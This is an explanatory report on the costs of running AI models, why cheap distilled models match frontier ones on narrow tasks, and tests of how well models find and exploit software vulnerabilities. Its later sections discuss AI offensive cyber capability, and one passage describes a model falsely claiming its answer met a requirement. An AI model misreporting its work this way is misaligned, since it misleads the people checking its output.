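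They also found tasks that a model solved at one setting and failed at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench, a test of working at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it moved up to its top setting. This is weak evidence that more reasoning hurts performance, because each agent task ran only once per setting, and a smaller test with repeated runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The reversals do show that the result of a single attempt depends heavily on luck, even for a strong model.

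Customers cannot easily learn any of this from their own bills. A successful run at high effort seems worth its price, and few people will pay for a second run to check whether low effort would have been enough. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) compared calls that explicitly requested high effort from a model with calls that omitted the setting. Requesting high effort added about one cent per call. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although the data were consistent with a gain of up to 4.7 points.

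### Measured costs in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes what it spends to run each one through its benchmarks. Its "cost per task" is the average over all the tasks a model attempts, solved or not. The figure includes the cost of reasoning and cached input, but not the cost of checking answers or any costs that result from failures. Comparisons are therefore fairest between models with similar scores.

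Three models meet that condition on the company's coding agent index. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Tier | Output price, per million tokens | Coding score | Cost per attempted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | Frontier | $15 | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Mid-tier | $20 | 58 | $12.61 |
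| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | Frontier | $40 | 58 | $15.47 |

Opus costs a third more per token than Neon but 84% more per task. Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus but only 23% more per task, so choosing Opus over Fable would have cut the bill for this work by less than a fifth. Google's model ran in Google's harness and the Claude models in Anthropic's, which may account for some of the difference.

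The gap between the two frontier models is much wider on the company's broader Intelligence Index, which also covers office work, science and factual knowledge. Neon scores 61 at $6.44 per attempted task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable, at maximum effort, scores 65 at $26.54. Fable costs about four times as much per task for four more points, and its average task takes 44 minutes, compared with 21 for Neon.

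Fable's token counts show why list prices predict these bills so badly. During the tests it wrote 275 million output tokens and read 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred for each output token. The output cost $11,000 at list price. The input would have cost about $226,000 without the discount for cached text, so that discount affects the bill far more than the output price does.

The model with the lower token price sometimes costs more to use. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts Opus 5.5 at $5.98 per attempted task. GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts it at $3.26 per task, apparently on the same set of tests. Similarly, DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run through the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

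These reversals seem to be common. *The Price of Thinking* cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that compared listed prices with actual costs for 336 combinations of models and tasks. The model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of them.

Cost comparisons between models can also change with the kind of work. At release, GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used a third of the tokens on coding tasks, so the two cost about the same per task. On the Intelligence Index, Astra's token savings were too small to offset its higher price, and it cost more for a similar score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the same model a cost of $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the index, about half the later figure, so a cost per task means little without the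 name and version of the test.

Developers' own comparisons can show larger cost differences. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The two models have the same list prices for input and output, so a twentyfold difference would have to come almost entirely from how many tokens they used and how many of those were cached. OpenAI chose the test, and Fable's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model.

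Cheaper models come close to the strongest ones on broad averages. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, put them at 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost. Later measurements roughly agree. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the mid-tier GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, matching GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from ten weeks earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's score is 92% of GPT-6.2 Astra's and 88% of Fable 5.2's.

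But a cheaper model that gets 90% of a stronger model's score on an index may almost never complete some of the tasks the stronger model can do, because the index averages over many tasks. Its low price doesn't help on those tasks, since the cost per success is enormous or infinite. For example, Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, although their scores on the Intelligence Index are only six points apart.

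The small tier is much further behind on these broad tests. Haiku 5.5 scores 36 on the Intelligence Index even at maximum effort. In August 2026, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 on an earlier version of the index at about $0.028 per attempted task, according to an Artificial Analysis chart that Willison described. The models that scored higher cost between about $0.40 and $3 per attempt, so a user could give DeepSeek's model at least 14 attempts for the cost of one by any of them.

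### Sending each request to a suitable model

Customers with many different tasks can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, which is called routing. In the simplest form, a person picks the model for each task. OpenAI recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly recommends Anthropic's Fable for long or difficult jobs and sees little reason to expect better results from it than from Opus on most others.

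An automatic router has to judge how hard a task is before any work starts, which is difficult to do from the request alone. "Fix the login bug" might need one changed line or a redesign. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose their own effort setting from the task description.

The alternative is to try the cheap option first and escalate only if it fails, an arrangement known as a cascade. Its average cost per task is

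cheap attempt + check + share of tasks that fail × (expensive attempt + check)

Suppose the small model from the earlier example solves 70% of a company's requests at the first attempt. The cascade then costs $0.35 per request instead of $1.00 if checking is free, and $0.61 instead of $1.20 if each check costs 20 cents. Trying the small model first saves money only if it solves more than 5% of requests with free checking, or more than about 21% with 20-cent checks.

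Sun and colleagues tested a version of this with effort settings of a single model. Their method started at the lowest setting and moved up only when an answer failed a correctness check. It matched or beat the top setting on every model and benchmark they tried, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. The method succeeds partly because it allows a second attempt, which a single run at top effort doesn't get. It also needs a reliable correctness check, and a model's self-assessment is a poor one. In one biology task on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol passed at low effort. At its highest setting, it wrote that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's checker found that it didn't.

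A user who loses access to the frontier model can still run the cheap part of a cascade, which covers 70% of the requests in the example. Repeated attempts will eventually solve those of the other 30% that the small model missed by bad luck, at a few cents each plus the cost of checking, but they are wasted on the ones it can't do at all.

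## What makes a capability narrow, and how small models acquire it

A cheap model can match a frontier model on the first try at some tasks, but fails at others no matter how many attempts it gets. Four tests largely predict which will happen, and a capability is narrow if its task passes all four.

- Someone has already selected the input, so the model does not have to search for the relevant text or code.
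- The task takes few steps, where a step is a stage that has to come out right before later ones can succeed.
- A person or, better, a program can recognise a right answer.
- The task needs little rare knowledge beyond what the prompt contains.

Difficulty is not one of the tests. A task can be narrow and still defeat nearly every human who tries it.

| Task | Input selected? | Few steps? | Right answer recognisable? | Little rare knowledge? |
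|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problem | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an answer key | Yes |
| Spotting a flaw in one function | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an attack on a test copy works | Mostly |
| Recalling an obscure fact | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a reference work | No |
| Week-long freelance project | Mostly | No | Only by a person's judgement | Varies |

Solving competition math problems is the clearest example of a narrow capability. Each problem fits in a paragraph, and on AIME the answer is a single whole number. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, but much of that is checking and abandoned approaches, and the argument that works can be fairly short.

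A function is a small named piece of a program, often a few dozen lines long. Running a proposed attack can confirm that a function has a flaw, but it is much harder to confirm that it has none. Deciding which of a program's thousands of functions to examine is a separate, broader task.

Recalling the year a small museum opened takes one step, but a model that never stored the year can't work it out by reasoning.

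Whether a job is narrow also depends on the harness. A search tool can supply the museum's opening year, and a program can select functions for the model and feed them to it one at a time.

### Why length separates tiers

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
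|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

A short test of single steps might not distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, but the 99% model is about 60 times as likely to complete a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row.

A low price can make up for a lower success rate per step only if the task is short enough. At 100 steps, the 95% model needs about 169 attempts per success and the 99% model about 2.7. If the weaker model costs an eightieth as much per attempt and checking is free, it is slightly cheaper per success. At 200 steps, it needs about 28,500 attempts, compared with 7 or 8 for the stronger model, and no price difference on the market is nearly large enough to make up for that.

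Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the longest task a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

longest task = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time can complete tasks of up to about 14 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99% reliability per step, the limit is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the longest task about ten times longer, though the score on a one-step test rises by less than one percentage point.

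The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The models came from two open-weight families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first.

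All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The larger models lasted considerably longer than the smaller ones. Running a model several times in parallel and combining the answers did not give the same benefit as using a larger model.

Reliability also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the conversation history, the models made more mistakes of their own at turn 100. Increasing the model's size did not fix this, but reasoning before answering did. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, while the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. A one-step test of simple addition can therefore miss a fivefold difference between two frontier models from 2025.

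Task length also separates models on more realistic work. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and its British counterpart had models attack a simulated company network along a path of 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reached step 17, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In the simple formula, reliabilities of about 96% and 99.3% per step would produce those averages. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model may get stuck at the same one every time, so the percentages only illustrate how small a difference in reliability could produce the gap.

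If a harness can detect each failed step and let the model retry it once, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 78%. With two retries, that chance is nearly 99%. This again assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. But it explains why a good harness helps a weak model so much on work that splits into checkable pieces, and why it helps less when nobody can tell until the end whether an early decision was right.

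### Whole projects

Most tasks in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are of that second kind. The index contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and the files needed for the job, so most of the input has already been selected, but it has to produce the whole piece of work. People compare the result with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional. They also found that automated systems could not yet judge the work.

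The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which was running below its highest effort setting.

A tiny difference in reliability per step could explain a gap that large. If every project took 100 steps (an invented figure), success rates of 41.3% and 21.3% would correspond to 99.1% and 98.5% per step. On a test of a thousand one-step questions, the models would differ by six or seven answers, which could easily be chance. Some of the real gap surely has other causes, such as better visual judgement.

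But the more expensive model doesn't always do better on long work. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the projects, fewer than the cheaper Opus 5.5.

### When extra ability no longer shows

Once a model answers every question on a test correctly, a better model cannot score higher. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, and it is the simplest reason cheap models match expensive ones.

Models that score about the same on one test can differ widely on another, as scores published by CAISI for seven models from 2025 show. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, all seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, they scored between 25.4% and 66.7%. DeepSeek's R1 was less than three points behind Anthropic's Opus 4 on MMLU-Pro and 41 points behind on SWE-bench Verified.

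If a cheap model matches a stronger one on multiple-choice questions, somebody who only wants such questions answered would waste money by paying for the stronger model. But the match doesn't show that the models are about equally able in general. Similarly, if every model tested finds one known flaw in a short piece of code, the result shows that they can all find that flaw, but not how they would compare on a subtler one.

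When a small model reaches the ceiling on a task, a stronger model gains nothing from its extra ability. Developers have several ways of getting a small model to that ceiling, and they usually combine them.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a stronger "teacher". In the most common version, the developer collects questions, has the teacher write out its reasoning and answer for each, discards the bad responses, and trains the student to predict the remaining ones token by token.

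The training objective is the one used in pretraining, applied to the teacher's text. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a cross-entropy loss, which is

loss = average of −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

Each of the teacher's tokens adds 0.11 to the sum if the student gave it a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if the student gave it 1%. An algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average, so the largest corrections come from the tokens to which the student gave a low probability.

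A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. Outsiders who use the teacher through an API usually get only text, often without the reasoning, because the leading companies hide most of it.

DeepSeek popularised this method for reasoning in 2025, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). DeepSeek trained several existing small models directly on reasoning generated by its large R1 model. The results were strong, and many other groups then used the same approach.

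On a narrow task, the student can outperform its teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) cites a small model that extracted information from biomedical text better than the model it had learned from. This can happen because the student trains on selected examples of one task. If the developer has removed the teacher's mistakes from those examples, the student learns from outputs that are better than the teacher's average.

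A sample of the teacher's answers covers only part of what the teacher can do, so the student learns little about situations the sample leaves out. The student also trains by continuing text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After an early mistake, it may be in a position that no training example covered.

The teacher's style matters as well as its ability. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. Switching to the briefer teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because that teacher skipped steps that a smaller model still needs to write down. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* also cites evidence that a teacher can be too far ahead of the student to be useful.

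Companies that own a frontier model are in the best position to do all this. Their terms generally forbid competitors to train on their models' output. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) suggests that these companies distil their own flagships into their cheap models, and notes that Haiku 5.5 came out two weeks after Opus 5.5. That timing is consistent with distillation, but the companies don't publish their training methods, so this is a guess.

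### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning requires a way to check the model's answers, but no example answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. These differences determine how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each attempt. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

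The method turns repeated sampling into a lasting improvement. A user who runs a model 22 times to get one good answer has to pay for 22 attempts again on the next problem, whereas a developer pays for the failed attempts once, during training, and the model succeeds more often at the first attempt afterward. Both approaches need a reliable checker and a model that is already right at least occasionally.

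In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Sina Weibo applied both methods to a model with only 3 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 3 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The researchers started from an open-weight coding model that Alibaba had pretrained.

The researchers began with distillation. Strong teacher models generated several different solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept this variety so that the student model would have more than one approach to try later. They discarded solutions with wrong final answers and programs that failed their tests. In a second round, they used only problems that needed long reasoning and that their earlier, smaller model had failed at least three times out of four.

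Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then on programming and then on science questions. The algorithm gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. A further mathematics stage gave slightly higher rewards to shorter correct solutions, so that users pay for fewer tokens. The researchers then collected the best reasoning from these stages, trained a single model on it, and finished by training that model to follow instructions.

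The table compares the result with another model of the same size and two much larger ones. AIME 2026 tests competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 29.1 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
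| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

The small model matches one with more than 200 times as many parameters on AIME. This is partly a ceiling effect, since nearly every strong model in the study's comparison scores above 90. The small model trails the two large models by 10 to 16 points on the harder programming problems in OJBench and by 12 to 17 points on science questions.

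The researchers also had the model produce 32 solutions to each problem, check the main claims in each, and choose the best-supported answer. That raised the AIME score to 97.1 but the GPQA-Diamond score only to 72.9. More computation helps much more when a model has made a reasoning error than when it lacks a fact.

The rivals' scores mostly come from their own developers' reports, so the testing conditions differ. Questions from any published test can also leak, so Xu and colleagues also used programming contests on the website LeetCode from April and May 2026, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Of its 128 first submissions, 123 passed all the hidden tests, compared with 122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This is good evidence that the model can solve new problems of a familiar kind. However, contest problems meet all four tests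 of narrowness, and the study did not try the model on long jobs in a large codebase.

The same group had reported a similar result with half as many parameters in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025).

### Better data and longer training

SmolLM3 and VibeThinker-3B are the same size and cost about the same per token to run, but SmolLM3 scores 41 on AIME and VibeThinker-3B scores 94. The difference comes from training, and much of it from the choice of examples. A small model has little capacity to spare for repetitive or mistaken text, so careful filtering probably helps it more than it helps a large one.

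Specialised training trades general ability for skill in one area. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, scores 84.0 on AIME 2026, ten points below VibeThinker-3B, but 76.2 on the science questions, six points above it. A developer who wants one cheap model for every customer has to weigh that trade-off differently from a research group focused on mathematics.

Longer training also helps. Each extra trillion tokens helps less than the one before, but for a heavily used model the inference savings described earlier can still justify the expense.

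Together these methods have steadily raised what a model of a given size can do. The model size needed to reach a given score on a reasoning test has fallen quickly, though the rate depends heavily on the test.

### How much a model can know

Facts are harder to fit into a small model than skills are, because one method can solve many equations, while knowing when one museum opened doesn't help a model work out when another did.

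In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on controlled sets of facts to measure how much factual knowledge the models could hold. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits, or 1.75 GB, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

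VibeThinker-3B could store at most about 6 billion bits, and DeepSeek V3.2 about 1.3 trillion. If an obscure fact takes 50 bits (an invented figure), the small model could hold at most 120 million such facts and the large one about 27 billion. Both would hold far fewer in practice, because models also use parameters for grammar and reasoning, and they may not store a fact that appears only once or twice in the training text.

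Larger models know more than a 7-billion-parameter model, even if the smaller model has enough capacity to store Wikipedia. Developers train on much more than Wikipedia, and training doesn't single out the facts that users will later ask about. Common facts come up thousands of times in training and leave less capacity for rare ones.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this on real models with 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of minor institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

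Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that factual knowledge scores for models of the same size rose by 0.13 points a month, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. Scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had become more compact as fast as reasoning skill is thought to have. So the training methods that let a small model catch up in mathematics have done little to improve its factual knowledge.

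The gap between tiers on such questions is large. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% and Haiku 4.5 scored 47.1%. Li warns that these scores understate what both models know, because recent Anthropic models often decline to answer when unsure.

Li found that the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models predicted their knowledge better than the number of active parameters. A company with enough traffic to fill large batches can therefore offer a model that is cheap per token and still contains a lot of knowledge.

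Knowledge is also the easiest of the four limits to work around. A search tool or a set of documents can put the missing fact in the prompt, so the small model only has to use it. This works well when the user knows which fact is missing, but less well when an expert would have noticed an obscure connection that nobody thought to look up.

### A skill that came with general coding

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, ran a rare experiment on where one narrow skill comes from. While training the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot planned to publish the weights and did not want a freely downloadable model to be better at hacking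 than anything already available, so it removed the security material and tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%.

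So 48 of the 57 points of improvement over K3 remained after the removal. But the scores are close enough to the maximum to hide part of the loss. If the three attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, compared with 13% for K3, and about 70% of the improvement would have remained. Either way, much of the skill seems to have come with general ability at coding and long tasks.

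There are other possible explanations. The launch post on Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The later training may have made that knowledge usable. The filters also probably missed some security material. A cleaner experiment would remove this material from the pretraining data as well, but that would require pretraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters again.

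The tasks were also fairly narrow, because the model got the relevant code and a hint, and a successful attack was easy to recognise. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. It also reported 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a later version of the cheap V4 Flash, which suggests that a model doesn't have to be as expensive as frontier models to do well on tasks like these.

Customers want small, cheap models that write and repair code well. If exploiting flaws in code is largely the same skill, developers can't easily improve a model's coding without also making it better at exploiting flaws, and removing training data that is obviously about exploits will reduce the risk only modestly.

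### Brittleness and minimum size

All this evidence comes from tests, and distilled models may look better on tests than they are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that heavily distilled models are more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suggests that below some number of parameters, a model is probably too small for strong general work as an agent, however it is trained. Epoch AI offers these as likely caveats and does not quantify either.

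*Probing to Refine* (2026) supports the worry about brittleness. It reports that a distilled model may solve a problem in one direction but fail the reverse, as if it could work out 5 − 2 = 3 but not 3 + 2 = 5. Such a model would do well on a test that contains only the familiar direction.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could recover after being put on a wrong track partway through a problem. Small students of three different teachers scored similarly on ordinary mathematics tests, but one teacher's students recovered noticeably less often. That teacher, with 32 billion parameters, had the same weakness, so in this case the brittleness came from the choice of teacher and not from the students' small size. A buyer comparing benchmark scores would not have noticed this weakness, but a developer who tested for it could choose a better teacher.

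Kimi K3 may be another example. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested this could explain why K3 clearly trailed the leading US models on cyberattack tests. The accusation is unproven, and K3's weakness could have other causes. If distillation did leave K3 with a gap, more reinforcement learning seems to have closed much of it within months, at least on Moonshot's own test.

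Other findings suggest that distillation does not mainly teach a model to pass tests. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pretraining improved performance on unfamiliar text and on separate tasks more easily than on text like the training data. A model that was only memorising would show the opposite pattern. VibeThinker-3B's results on new programming contests are also evidence against memorisation, but only for one kind of problem.

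The idea of a minimum size is harder to test. Haiku 5.5 scores far below Fable 5.2 on broad indexes, but the two differ in training as well as size, and nobody outside Anthropic knows by how much. Guesses about what small models can't do have also turned out to be wrong. Few people in 2024 would have expected a model with 3 billion parameters to score 94% on a competition like AIME.

There is more reason to expect a minimum model size for agent work than for mathematics. A freelance project draws on hundreds of small facts about file formats, software and what clients in a given trade expect. A small model can look these up, but each search adds another step where it can make an error.

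## Did cheap models match Claude Mythos? The vulnerability tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Within days AISLE, a small security company, reported that models costing as little as 11 cents per million tokens could reproduce much of the same analysis. Some readers concluded that cheap models had caught up. In May, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reported that a smaller, cheaper model needed more help from its user but was "also just as good".

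One model is as good as another at a task if, under the same conditions, it succeeds as often and makes mistakes as often. The April 2026 tests mostly measured how often the models succeeded.

### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working attack built on one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic described only a few in detail.

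Most of the later argument concerned two of these. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, could give an outsider full control of a machine that shares files over a network. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is also free and known for its security, let an outsider crash the machine.

Anthropic's harness was fairly simple. The model first ranked a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a serious flaw. The harness then started separate copies of the model on the most promising files. Each copy had tools to run the program and test its guesses about flaws. Another copy reviewed the reports and threw out the trivial ones. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings.

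Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became common. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access, including the programme's 12 members.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos could find complex vulnerabilities, but that Anthropic was most concerned about its ability to turn them into complete attacks, or exploits. In one experiment on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits.

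### The stages of the work

Stanislav Fort objected in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Anthropic's announcement treated several different jobs as a single ability. Fort founded AISLE, which had been finding and repairing flaws in open-source software since mid-2025. The table shows how each stage Fort listed does on the previous section's tests of narrowness.

| Stage | The job | Is it narrow? |
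|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Choose which parts of a large program to examine | No, because nobody has selected the input |
| Detection | Spot what is wrong in a given piece of code | Yes |
| Triage | Separate real flaws from false alarms and judge how serious they are | Yes, if a program can test the report |
| Repair | Correct the code without breaking anything | Usually, if the software has good tests |
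| Exploitation | Build a working attack | Often not, because it can take many steps |

A cheap model might therefore match Mythos at detection and be useless at exploitation. Fort tested mainly detection.

All the companies in this dispute had something to sell: AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security products, and Anthropic sells the model.

### AISLE's tests

Fort took the faulty FreeBSD function out of its program and gave it to eight small, cheap or open-weight models. Fort explained in the prompt what the function did and which of its data came from outside, then called each model once, without tools or any way to run code.

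All eight found the flaw. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 3.6 billion active parameters, priced at $0.11 per million tokens. It correctly calculated how much memory the function had left and rated the flaw as critical. At least some of the models are unlikely to have memorised the answer, since DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.

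The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it depends on several conditions that look harmless or impossible on their own. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the full chain of reasoning, and it proposed essentially the same fix the OpenBSD developers made. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, said the OpenBSD code was robust.

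A third exercise tested for false alarms with a short Java program that appears to have a textbook vulnerability. The program is harmless because it discards the user's input before it can do any damage. Fort gave it to more than 25 models. GPT-OSS-20b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 all correctly classified the code as safe. Of thirteen Anthropic models, eight got it wrong, four gave partly right or hedged answers, and only Opus 4.6 was clearly right.

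Fort described this as close to "inverse scaling", where smaller models do better than larger ones. The full results are more mixed. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both top models when they came out, were right in all three of their runs, while cheap models such as Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma 4 were wrong. The test is also a single question, and Fort ran much of it in May 2025. It's decent evidence that a high price doesn't guarantee a right answer, but it doesn't show that small models are generally better at avoiding false alarms.

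### The repaired code

After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions through most of the same models, three times each.

Six models completed all the runs. They detected the flaw in the original code in 18 of 18 runs, and they also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18.

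| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on repaired code | Grade on OpenBSD flaw | Harmless Java program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 0 of 3 | A+ | Wrong |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 1 of 3 | F | Right in 3 of 4 runs |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 2 of 3 | D | Wrong |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 3 of 3 | C | Right |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 3 of 3 | A− | Right |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 3 of 3 | B− | Right |
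| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 1 of 1 | B+ | Wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ | Wrong |

GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called both the faulty and the repaired code vulnerable every time. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would have scored as well. The models did point to the right place in the faulty code and explain what was wrong with it, but a user couldn't have told from their verdicts which version was faulty.

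GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that made no errors in its three runs, but three runs are too few to show much. A model that raised false alarms half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three runs. GPT-OSS-120b also failed the Java exercise.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose 10 of a program's 100,000 functions have a serious flaw, and a model finds all 10. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions, it produces about 1,000 false reports along with the 10 true ones.

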